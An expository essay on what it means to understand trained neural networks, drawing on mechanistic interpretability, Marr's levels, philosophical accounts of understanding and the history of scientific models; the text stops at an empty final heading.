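# What counts as understanding a learned system that works without an analytical account

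## What a trained network is, and what its makers do not know about it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, and an automatic training procedure determines its exact form. Such networks predict how proteins fold, play Go better than any person and solve advanced mathematical problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no human knows how to program a machine to do these things. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network by its mechanism, the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. Behaviour here means only which outputs a system gives for which inputs. Researchers disagree about what such an explanation should contain and whether a network that already works needs one.

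### Parameters, activations and training

A network computes in layers, one after another. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list. To get one number of the new list, a unit in the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit then computes

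h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are parameters, which stay the same for every input after training. The values x and h are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention layers, which determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. These layers too consist of multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions.

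Before training, the parameters hold random values and the outputs are useless. The designers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and a program then lowers it by gradient descent. For each parameter the program works out the slope, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little while the rest stayed put. It then shifts every parameter a small distance downhill:

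w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. The program repeats this update thousands or millions of times. If the task is addition, the designers supply pairs of numbers with their correct sums, and each update makes the network slightly more likely to output the correct sums. The program contains no method of adding, and the person who started it never supplies one.

The companies that build the largest networks describe their own position this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training, while the specific behaviours emerge as billions of weights are adjusted. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei writes that developers at his company, Anthropic, set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He contrasts this with ordinary software,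 where a character in a video game speaks a line because somebody programmed it to.

A network's weights can be readable. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts set every connection of small networks by hand to compute logical functions, and a reader could follow why each number had its value. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, revived the practice by having an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code, set the weights of small transformers directly, without any training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including addition, the best of the three language models they tried wrote networks that scored 100% on 2,000 fresh examples. For greatest common divisors, the agent used a block of three ReLU units repeated 1,000 times. Each pass replaces a pair of numbers with their difference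 and the smaller of the two, a version of Euclid's method.

Mehta and colleagues also had the language model describe each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the same model rebuilt the algorithmic networks from those descriptions with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that a short description captures how these networks work, but less direct evidence that a person could follow it. The method did worse on language. It failed at recognising paraphrases, and its best classifier of positive and negative sentiment depends on 1,515 individually written word patterns. The agent could translate known algorithms for sorting or addition into weights, but no such algorithm is known for language, which is why training is useful there.

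Training also leaves open which algorithm a network will learn. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts earlier work which found that transformers learn one of two different algorithms even for addition with remainders. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what networks have learned, and has given less attention to how and why the learned mechanisms form.

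### Knowing every number

The makers of a network have a file containing every parameter. They can run the network on any input, record every activation and repeat the run exactly. For a given text, the network returns the same probabilities for the next word every time. A chatbot can still answer the same question in different ways because the surrounding software uses those probabilities to draw each word at random. The makers can also set any internal value to a number they choose and observe the effect.

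Few scientists have such good access to what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces of the universe and can move each atom at will. But this access does not explain how the network does its task, which is why they call interpretability a "strange science". Its objects are artificial and formal, like those of algebra, but researchers have to study them as naturalists study an organism, by observation, conjecture and experiment. Individual weights or units are generally not the quantities that would explain the network's behaviour, so researchers have to posit those quantities and then look for evidence that they exist.

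Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which may be too strong. He compares making a network to growing a plant under chosen conditions, and farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing how a seed works. Having complete knowledge of the parts without understanding the procedure does seem new.

The position has not fundamentally changed since he wrote. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They call the gap between what networks can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and think it may widen as networks grow.

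### Understanding the world and understanding the network

People who complain that neural networks give no understanding often conflate two questions. The first is whether a network helps people understand its target, the thing in the world that it models, such as a protein, a planetary system or a person's choices. The second is whether people understand the network itself.

Amodei is writing about the target when he says that AI has improved the prediction of DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it finds often give biologists no insight. Mehta and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience. Large networks predict how a brain will respond to a picture or a story more accurately than the classical models do, but it remains unclear which features of the picture or story drive the response. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead want to explain the network itself. They note that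 much earlier research sought explanations of a network's results to help with some task, such as medical diagnosis, whereas they treat the application as secondary.

The answers can differ. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A doctor would learn nothing about the disease from a complete explanation of this network, but would learn something about the data, so the questions are not wholly independent. Mehta and colleagues found a real case of this when they wrote readable models of brain responses to spoken stories. Because they could see what the models computed, they identified a confound in the dataset.

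People can also understand a task well without understanding how a network performs it. Addition is well understood, for example, but a network trained to add may still be opaque.

### Marr's three levels

Many researchers use a scheme from the study of vision to describe what is missing in such a case. David Marr (1982), a British neuroscientist, argued that completely understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels. His example was a cash register.

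The top level is the computational theory, which states what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and Marr derived the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Marr noted that these conditions define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be computing the wrong function, however well it ran.

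The middle level, representation and algorithm, describes how the machine writes numbers and what steps it takes to get from the inputs to the output. A register may use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. The choice of notation matters because each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. For example, it is easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten when it is written in decimal, and whether it is a power of two when it is written in binary.

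The lowest level is the physical device. A child adding on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, since many algorithms can compute the same function and many devices can run the same algorithm. He also doubted that knowing the parts is enough to know the whole. Physicists, for example, describe a gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without writing an equation for each particle.

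Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Marr's levels to neural networks, placing the multiplications by the weights, and the chips that carry them out, at the lowest level. They say people know essentially everything about that level; the gap in understanding is at the higher levels. The full list of multiplications is an algorithm in a literal sense, since anybody who carried it out with pencil and paper would reach the network's answer. But a description at Marr's middle level must also specify the representation, and the list doesn't include what any of the intermediate numbers stand for.

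### Three devices that add

We can compare these kinds of knowledge using three devices that perform the same small task, addition modulo 113. The answer is the ordinary sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 112, minus 113 if that sum is 113 or more, so 100 and 50 give 37. It works like a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

- **The table** has 113 rows and 113 columns, and therefore 12,769 entries. To add two numbers, one finds the row of the first and the column of the second and reads the entry where they cross.
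- **The trained network** comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It is a transformer with a single layer.
- **The rule** reads "add, then take the remainder on division by 113".

The network receives each number as a list of 113 digits, all zero except for a one in that number's position. It turns each list into 128 activations, passes these through four attention heads and then 512 ReLU units, and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. These dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, or nearly 18 per table entry, so the network had enough room to store the whole table.

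Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the other 8,940 or so as a test. They ran 40,000 rounds of gradient descent, each on all the training pairs, with an added pressure that pulls the weights towards zero. Early in training the network answered the training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 rounds its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. The network they analysed had an average loss of 0.00000024 on the test pairs. A single wrong answer would have made that average at least 300 times larger, so the network answered every test pair correctly.

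The table, the network and the rule give the same answer on all 12,769 pairs. Only their answers are identical, since the network also produces scores, which have no counterpart in the other two. At Marr's top level, all three have the same description, addition modulo 113, and the same computer could run each of them, so they can differ only at his middle level, that of algorithm and representation.

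Correct answers do not reveal that difference. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so success at a task leaves open how a network achieves it. They add that behaviour can still be useful evidence, because algorithms often fail in characteristic ways. Marr used such evidence, from perceptual experiments, to conclude that his first algorithm for depth vision was not the one the brain uses. The three adders make no mistakes to compare, so an investigator has to look inside them to tell them apart.

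The investigator would be able to see every entry in the table and would only have to look one up. But no entry identifies the operation as addition, and anyone who needed sums modulo 127 would have to get a new table. The rule fits on one line and would work for 127 with one number changed. But it doesn't include instructions for adding or finding a remainder, so a person who could do neither couldn't use it to get sums.

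The network's parameters are as visible as the entries of the table. It succeeds on pairs that were not in its training data, which shows that it did more than store the pairs it was given. Nanda and colleagues later recovered from the weights a procedure that uses sines and cosines. Before they did, a person who had the file could predict every answer the network would give by running it on all 12,769 pairs and writing out the table. Whether that person understood the network, and what the recovered procedure added, depends on what understanding requires.

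## What it takes to understand something

Philosophers of science long neglected understanding. Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s onwards shaped the modern theory of explanation, regarded it as subjective and marginal (Chirimuuta 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*). Scientists more often describe it as the aim of their work. Philosophers have since taken it up, and in 2017 alone four of them published books about it. Most of the resulting accounts concern people's understanding of planets, gases or atoms. The accounts also apply to trained networks, but their conclusions about those networks differ.

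### Grasping a correct explanation

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of statements with a certain structure. In Hempel's version, for example, the statements include a law of nature and together logically imply the thing to be explained. To grasp the explanation, a person has to grasp that each statement holds and how the statements fit together.

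Strevens argues that understanding something takes more than knowledge. Suppose a student knows Newton's laws, and a reliable teacher has told him that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The student knows every statement in the explanation and that the argument is valid. But if he doesn't grasp how Newton's laws entail Kepler's, he does not understand why planets obey Kepler's laws. Strevens intends this as an objection to Khalifa, who claims in *EMU Defended* that theories of how people know explanations already capture everything important about scientific understanding. In 2013 Strevens left open what grasping is, calling it perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. He later proposed, in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it.

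The best argument that understanding requires a correct explanation is that people can feel they understand something when their explanation is wrong. Young-earth creationists, for example, believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow this account perfectly and feel that it makes sense of the canyon, but they do not understand how the canyon formed.

The philosopher Peter Lipton offered several cases of understanding without explanation. In one, someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, yet be unable to put this into words. Strevens replies that a person can grasp an explanation that she cannot state. In another case, Malloy, a much better boxer than Wilson, has agreed to lose to him in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him down with a lucky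 punch in the fifth. Lipton held that a spectator who knows only about the deal understands why Wilson won. Strevens answers that she has the wrong explanation, which seems right. The case matters for networks because she would still have predicted the winner correctly.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt puts more emphasis on the skill of the person who uses a theory. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the data and rests on an intelligible theory. In the version that Chirimuuta quotes, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Whether they can do this depends on their skill, since a trained physicist can foresee results that a beginner would have to work out.

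De Regt and Dennis Dieks argued for the requirement by imagining an oracle that always predicts observations correctly. The oracle would not count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it generated its predictions. Chirimuuta illustrates this kind of grasp with a simple linear model of a neuron in the visual system, in which light in a certain region of the visual field raises the neuron's response. Anyone who knows the model expects more light there to produce a stronger response, without calculating anything. She argues that trained networks predict such responses much more accurately but give scientists less understanding of what the neurons compute.

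False theories can be intelligible, which is a problem for this account. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and they could reason fluently with the idea. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers accept that these chemists understood combustion, but Strevens denies it. He says that historians today understand the phlogiston theory, since they can use it to construct explanations that would be correct if the theory were true, but that this is different from understanding combustion. He also objects to requiring the ability to construct explanations, because a person may understand the tides without being able to derive them from the theory of gravity.

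### Compression and the zip file

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A trained logician usually remembers only the main idea, the rules of the system and some general methods, and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld concludes that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation.

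He measures shortness by minimum description length, a method from statistics that adds two lengths together:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when described with the help of H. For a long string of alternating zeros and ones, the hypothesis "it alternates, starting with zero" leaves almost nothing else to record. The method also discourages overfitting, in which a hypothesis fits every random error in the data and then predicts new data badly.

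Zip files are an obvious problem for this account. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, a forum post, credits a user called jake_mendel with asking why zipping a network's weights doesn't count as understanding the network. A zip program probably shrinks the weights more than any current interpretability technique does, yet nobody learns how a network works by zipping it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about data files in general.

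Wilkenfeld has a reply to objections of this kind. A computer could store a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but it would be very surprising if a person could reconstruct a proof that way, and only compressions that a person can use count as understanding. The forum post contains a more specific requirement: a person should be able to answer a question about one part of the network by consulting a small part of the compressed version. A comment below it gives an example of a more useful compression. A network might contain the numbers 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785, arranged in a square. A zip program would look for patterns in the digits, whereas a person who knows some geometry can replace all four numbers with "rotate by 54 degrees". (The comment has 36 degrees, which is a slip.)

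The reply works, but it relies on usability to explain much of what shortness was supposed to explain. Wilkenfeld insists that the ratio still matters, since a person who can derive many new results from a theory understands it better than someone who can derive only one from the same material. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give compression a smaller role. They argue that people use the concept of understanding to identify those with robust competence, whom they can trust and learn from. On their view, compression is only the "representational shadow" of comprehension. Neither view implies that every network has a short description.

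### Knowing what depends on what

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén proposes that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. A diagram of causes and effects is a simple example. Such a model also shows which things have no effect on which others.

Dellsén uses this negative information to argue against accounts of understanding that require an explanation. The fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetic forces, is about 1/137, and no accepted theory explains the value. Suppose that nothing does explain it. A physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague still looking for a reason, although she would have gained no explanation. Dellsén also discusses Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which assumed that electrons orbit the nucleus only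 at certain fixed distances. This assumption explained why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, but the model did not explain why the orbits were fixed. Dellsén argues that it still improved people's understanding of the atom.

Someone who thinks understanding requires explanation can deny that anyone understands a brute fact, and Dellsén admits that his cases are not conclusive. Trained networks pose a harder problem for him. A network's parameter file, together with the order of operations, is a perfectly accurate and complete dependency model, yet having it is not enough to understand the network. Understanding therefore depends on whether a person can grasp the model, and Dellsén uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation to the model is required.

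### Control without insight

All the accounts so far require some insight into how a thing works. Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, argues that scientists who use computer simulations often work without that insight. In 1990 Uzi Landman and his co-workers published a simulation of a nickel tip touching a sheet of gold. When they withdrew the tip, the gold stretched into a wire about a nanometre in size. This amazed Landman, even though he had built the simulation on well-known physical laws. Microscopists confirmed the effect some years later. Knowing the laws had not been enough to predict the wire, because the equations for so many interacting particles are too hard to solve. Lenhard calls this obstacle the "complexity barrier".

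Landman could still learn how a simulation behaved by varying it. In a later study, his team simulated a lubricant in a tiny gap between two sliding surfaces. The long molecules formed orderly layers, which increased the friction. When the researchers made the gap oscillate, the layers broke up and the friction fell. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding. The researchers could control the phenomenon and find rules for building things, although they could not see how the laws produced it.

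The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that people lose understanding when they cannot break a computation into steps that are each acceptable. Lenhard agrees that this is true if understanding means insight. He concedes that explanations from theory are better, but thinks they may be unattainable in much of nanoscience.

De Regt's oracle is a hard case for Lenhard, because it would give people predictions without any understanding. Wilkenfeld holds that someone who knows only which button starts a predictive program does not understand much. Landman did more than press a button, since he found out which changes reduce friction. But his experience covers only the conditions he tried, so it gives him little reason for confidence about others. Lenhard treats the validity of simulations as an open problem, and notes that aircraft makers who design by simulation still check real prototypes carefully.

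### Useful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding doesn't have to rest on truths, because scientists gain understanding from models that are false. The ideal gas model, for example, falsely assumes that molecules exert no long-range forces on one another, but physicists use it to understand Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Chirimuuta takes a similar view. In the cases she studied, neuroscientists gained more understanding from the less accurate models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding consists in having true information.

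Strevens replies that people misread idealised models when they take them literally. When physicists set the long-range forces to zero, they are claiming that those forces make no difference to whether Boyle's law approximately holds, and that claim can be true. By the same reasoning, an economic model with perfectly rational people is correct only if human irrationality makes no difference to the result, which Strevens thinks is often far from obvious.

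For networks, this reply has a practical advantage. An explanation that ignores nine tenths of a network's weights is false as a description of the network, but on Strevens's reading it amounts to the claim that those weights make no difference to the behaviour in question. An investigator can test that claim by setting the weights to zero and checking whether the behaviour changes. Some scores for explanations use this kind of test. Being able to test such claims turns much of the dispute into a factual question about which parts of the network matter.

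Other positions fall in between. Dellsén allows a person to give up some accuracy for a more comprehensive model. In *Muddy understanding* (2017), Wilkenfeld treats accuracy and the abilities that understanding brings as separate merits, so one person's understanding can be more accurate and another's more useful.

### The verdicts on the three adders

What these accounts imply about the adders depends partly on whether the question is about addition or about the device.

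The table is very easy to understand as a device. Each answer depends on only one entry, which should satisfy both Strevens and Dellsén. But someone could memorise every entry and know every sum without understanding addition. In a similar case, Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he counts himself as understanding multiplication because he can also get the products by repeated addition. A person might notice that each row of the adding table repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. She could then predict entries without looking them up, as de Regt requires, and replace the table with a short description. A zip program could use the same pattern to shrink the table, but its user would learn nothing about the pattern.

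Someone who can follow the rule does well on every account of understanding. She can tell without calculating that adding 1 to either number raises the answer by 1, or takes it from 112 back to 0. She also knows that the answer depends only on the sum of the two numbers.

The accounts disagree most about the network. A person can have the file of parameters without having recovered the procedure inside it. Every output follows from the parameters, but she can't see how, like the student who learned from his teacher that Newton's laws entail Kepler's. The file also doesn't compress the table, since at 32 bits per parameter it takes up about 80 times as much space as the table does at 7 bits per entry.

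The network meets De Regt's criterion for its behaviour but not for its mechanism. Because it answers every pair correctly, anyone who can add can foresee its answers without running it, so "it adds modulo 113" is an intelligible theory of its behaviour. But that theory would not tell them, for instance, what would happen if they deleted one of the 512 ReLU units. Lenhard would probably be more generous. Someone who had spent months changing internal values and watching the answers might know how to damage or restore particular sums, and on his account that is already a kind of understanding.

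### Explanations that nobody can follow

In one sense, the person with the file already has an explanation of the network. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that writers on machine learning often confuse having an explanation with being able to understand it. The paper takes four standard accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and argues that each applies to networks of any complexity.

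Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue. It has 18 layers and learned from 41,479 mammograms. In a clinic, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. On Hempel's account, one explains a classification by deducing it from laws and particular facts. Here the facts are the numbers that make up the image. The laws describe how the weights turn those numbers into an output, and include the rule that assigns the image to the most probable class. Hempel also accepted statistical explanations, so one could explain the network's accuracy from its training procedure and data. Of the other two accounts, one explains an event by the causal processes that led to it, and the other by the parts and activities that regularly produce it. A description of the signals that pass between units and layers would satisfy both.

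An explanation that takes the form of a valid argument is still an explanation when it has millions of premises, because the argument is still valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity can prevent people from understanding an explanation but does not stop it from being one. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

It is debatable whether weights can serve as laws. A typical law covers all iron and all magnets, whereas a list of weights describes a single object, and Erasmus and colleagues call these premises only "law-like". Philosophers who think that an explanation has to produce understanding will reject the argument. But they would agree that the numbers are all there and that nobody can follow them, so the disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Distinguishing between lacking an explanation and being unable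 to follow one is still useful, because the first calls for more facts about the network and the second calls for the same facts in a different form.

### What makes a model transparent

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes three things people mean by a transparent model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, even on a new dataset.

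Whether the table is simulatable depends on whether one counts the steps needed to get an answer or the size of the table. An answer takes only one look-up, but no ordinary person could hold the whole table in mind. Zachary Lipton makes this point about decision trees, which sort a case through a series of questions. A very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people routinely call trees interpretable and networks opaque.

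A person would have to do more than 200,000 multiplications to work through the trained adder's computation of one sum by hand. At ten seconds each, that would take over three weeks without a break, so the network fails the test of simulatability. Someone who could calculate faster would understand the network no better unless they also knew what the intermediate numbers stood for, which is what decomposability requires.

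A decomposable model can still be misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who took that weight for the effect of the vaccine could get it backwards. Training a network is even less transparent. Its designers know the rule that updates the weights, but Zachary Lipton points out that they cannot guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. He adds that humans are not transparent in any of these ways. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

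### Tests of understanding

In practice, people judge understanding by what someone can do. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* defends the stronger view that understanding is itself an ability. On this view, understanding consists of knowing what depends on what, and a person shows it by correctly inferring what would have happened if things had been different. Strevens treats the ability to construct explanations as strong evidence of understanding, but not as understanding itself. Either way, the accounts suggest four tests. When the tests are about a network, the person has to commit to an answer before running it, because anyone with the file can run it and read the result.

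1. Answering what-if questions. This test follows most directly from the accounts of Dellsén and de Regt. A person who understands the network should be able to say which answers will change if somebody sets a particular unit to zero.

2. Predicting failures. Since the three adders make no mistakes, an examiner would have to damage them first. With the table this is easy: a blot on one entry spoils one sum. Zachary Lipton describes a more serious case, a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, presumably because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. Someone who knew this could foresee the harm if hospitals used the model to decide who needs treatment most.

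3. Repairing. The person has to remove a fault, leave the rest of the behaviour intact and have a reason for choosing that change. Landman's oscillating gap comes close to passing. Retraining a network on its errors may not, because the training program finds the change and the person may never learn what it was.

4. Rebuilding. Wilkenfeld's logician can reconstruct a proof from a few ideas, while the student who memorised it cannot. For a network, the person would have to write a working copy from a short description. But anyone who knows addition can write a program that matches the trained adder on every pair, so a copy is evidence that she understands the network only if its intermediate steps match too.

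## Models that describe and models that imitate

Two devices can match on every input and still work differently inside, as the three adders do. The same is true of a model and its target, such as a planet, a tide or a person. A mimicking model reproduces its target's behaviour, but not necessarily in the same way the target produces it. An analytical model describes a structure of its target and keeps chosen properties of it, so that people can derive consequences from the model. "Keeps" has an exact algebraic definition here.

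### Preserving a structure

Let g be the rule that takes each state of the target to the next one, and let f be the corresponding rule for the model. A map h translates states of the target into states of the model. The model preserves the target's step if, for every state x of the target,

h(g(x)) = f(h(x))

The left side is the result of letting the target take a step and then translating its new state. The right side is the result of translating first and then applying the model's rule. If the two sides agree after one step from every state, they agree after any number of steps, because the equation applies again at each new state. To learn about the target a thousand steps from now, one can translate its current state once and apply the model's rule a thousand times. The target can be anything that has states, including the inside of a network.

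Keeping only the last digit of a whole number is a map of this kind. If the target's step is "add 25", the model's step is "add 5 and keep the last digit". From 17, the target goes to 42. The model starts from 7, gets 12 and keeps the 2, which is the last digit of 42. The model always matches the target's last digit, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. The map also preserves multiplication. For example, 17 × 25 is 425 and 7 × 5 is 35, and both end in 5. It does not preserve order, since 17 is less than 25 but 7 is more than 5.

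The first digits of two numbers do not determine the first digit of their sum. For example, 17 + 25 is 42, and 11 + 21 is 32. Both sums add a number that begins with 1 to a number that begins with 2, but the answers begin with 4 and 3. A model that received only the 1 and the 2 could not get both right, whatever its rule, so a bad choice of h can make a good f impossible.

A model can satisfy the equation and still be useless. If h sends every state of the target to a single state, the equation holds but the model is worthless. The equation also holds if h changes nothing and f is a complete table of the target's steps, but then the model describes nothing. An analytical model therefore has to state a structure and keep properties that somebody cares about. For example, the table of sums modulo 113 contains every fact about that operation, but a reader would have to compare thousands of entries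 to learn whether the order of the two numbers matters. A reader who has the rule can derive the answer from ordinary addition.

### From Hertz to Ashby

The physicist Heinrich Hertz stated the same condition in the introduction to his *Principles of Mechanics* (1894). He wrote that people form images of external objects so that whatever necessarily follows from the images in thought is an image of what necessarily follows in nature. He thought people could not know whether their images agree with things in any other respect. According to *Mechanistic Images in Geometric Form* (2005), a book about his mechanics, Hertz held that a law-like account of nature requires hypothetical, unobservable things, so he viewed theories as images of the world and not as its true design. He accepted that different images might fit the same objects.

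Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, applied the idea to machines and brains in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys that adds oscillations of different frequencies to give the water level at a port. Craik counted it as a model, even though it does not look like a tide, because it "works in the same way as the process it parallels", at least in the aspects that matter to the user. He suggested that people think in a similar way, by translating events into symbols, deriving further symbols and translating these back into events. Podnieks (2018) points out in *Philosophy of Modeling* that Craik also asked why such modelling is possible, and answered that the world consists of a few kinds of basic unit, so the same patterns recur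 in different places.

Craik used "model" and "imitate" as synonyms, and his definition requires a shared structure. Two years later the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener added that the structure should be simpler than the target's. In *The Role of Models in Science* they wrote that nobody can grasp any substantial part of the universe without replacing it with such a model. They also joked that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A model that leaves nothing out is no easier to understand than its target. Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, counts their paper among the first self-conscious statements of how and why scientists use models.

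W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, supplied the algebra in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called two machines isomorphic if relabelling the states of one turns it into the other. In one of his examples, a mechanical device with a spring and a heavy wheel obeys the same equation as an electrical circuit, so an engineer can build the circuit to find out how the wheel will move. When several states of one machine correspond to a single state of the other, as with last digits, the relation is a homomorphism. Ashby noted that models of living things rarely meet even this standard directly. Instead, a simplified version of the model matches a simplified version of the target. A tin mouse, for example, can be a good model of a mouse if one ignores the tin in one and the protein in the other.

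Other definitions do not require a model to share a structure with what it models. In 1965 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote that one object is a model of another to the extent that an observer can use it to answer the questions that interest him about the other. The philosopher Leo Apostel had suggested something similar in 1960. By these definitions, a look-up table is a good model. The definitions capture how people use the word, and they are right that a model's purpose determines which properties it has to keep. But they cannot distinguish a look-up table of sums from the rule for addition, because both answer every question about sums.

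The equation can be hard to check in practice. Podnieks distinguishes models that simplify something people can fully observe from models that posit hidden things, such as atoms or black holes. In the second case, nobody can look at the target's state, translate it and compare. Scientists can only propose hidden states and test what follows from them.

### Turing's two papers

The mathematician Giuseppe Longo's *Laplace, Turing and the "imitation game" impossible geometry* draws the distinction between models and imitations from two papers by Alan Turing. A model, in Longo's sense, is a mathematical proposal about the causal structure of a phenomenon, and the proposal may be right or wrong. An imitation simulates the phenomenon without proposing a causal structure, and it may deceive the observer. For example, a one-line program can produce a string of zeros and ones that nobody can tell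 apart from a record of electron spins. But the program is deterministic, and on the usual interpretation of quantum physics the spins are not.

In 1950 Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. The machine only has to give convincing answers, and Turing did not propose that it should work like a brain. He denied that the nervous system is a discrete-state machine, one that jumps between separate, definite states as a digital computer does, but he argued that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. A differential analyser, which is an analogue computer, would give a slightly inaccurate value for pi. A digital computer could produce similar errors, from an entirely different cause, by choosing at random among values from 3.12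 to 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and lower probabilities for the others.

Turing's 1952 paper on biological form is a model in Longo's sense. It asks how a uniform ball of cells could develop spots, stripes or limbs. As Serban (2017), in *Turing Patterns and Biological Explanation*, explains, the surprising part of the answer is that two processes which each even things out can together produce a pattern. One process is a set of chemical reactions that settles to a steady state. The other is diffusion, which normally spreads chemicals evenly. For a whole tissue the equation is

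∂c/∂t = f(c) + D∇²c

where c lists the concentrations of the chemicals, f gives the effect of the reactions and the last term gives the effect of diffusion.

Turing showed how this works with two neighbouring cells and two chemicals. Inside each cell the amounts X and Y change at the rates

dX/dt = 5X − 6Y + 1

dY/dt = 6X − 7Y + 1

When X and Y are both 1, their amounts stay constant. If the cells are sealed off, any small disturbance eventually dies away. But a disturbance can grow if the chemicals leak between the cells in proportion to the difference in their amounts, with a constant of 0.5 for X and 4.5 for Y. For example, the first cell might have slightly too much of both, with X at 1.06 and Y at 1.02, and the second slightly too little, with X at 0.94 and Y at 0.98. In the first cell, the reactions add X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22, while leakage removes X at 0.06 and Y at 0.18.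 The net gains are 0.12 and 0.04, exactly twice the excesses of 0.06 and 0.02, so the excesses grow exponentially and the cells become increasingly different. This happens because Y, which slows the production of X, leaks away faster than X does.

If Turing's model is right, biologists should be able to find a pair of chemicals that interact in this way and spread at different speeds, so the model could turn out to be false. When researchers applied it to the fruit fly embryo, they found that a complex cascade of interactions produces the pattern. Serban wrote in 2017 that definitive experimental proof of Turing's mechanism was still lacking. She also notes that different mechanisms, such as cells pulling on the material around them, lead to the same kinds of pattern, so a match with real stripes cannot show which mechanism is at work. A program that copied stripes from photographs of zebras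 would match real stripes better than Turing's equations do, but no discovery about chemicals could count against it.

By Longo's definition, a model differs from an imitation in what somebody proposes, and a proposal can fail. Whether the equation for preserving structure holds depends only on the two systems. So a system built only to imitate might preserve its target's structure, and one seriously proposed as a model might not. Trained networks are interesting because they might preserve structure even though the people who train them usually propose none.

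### The restart test

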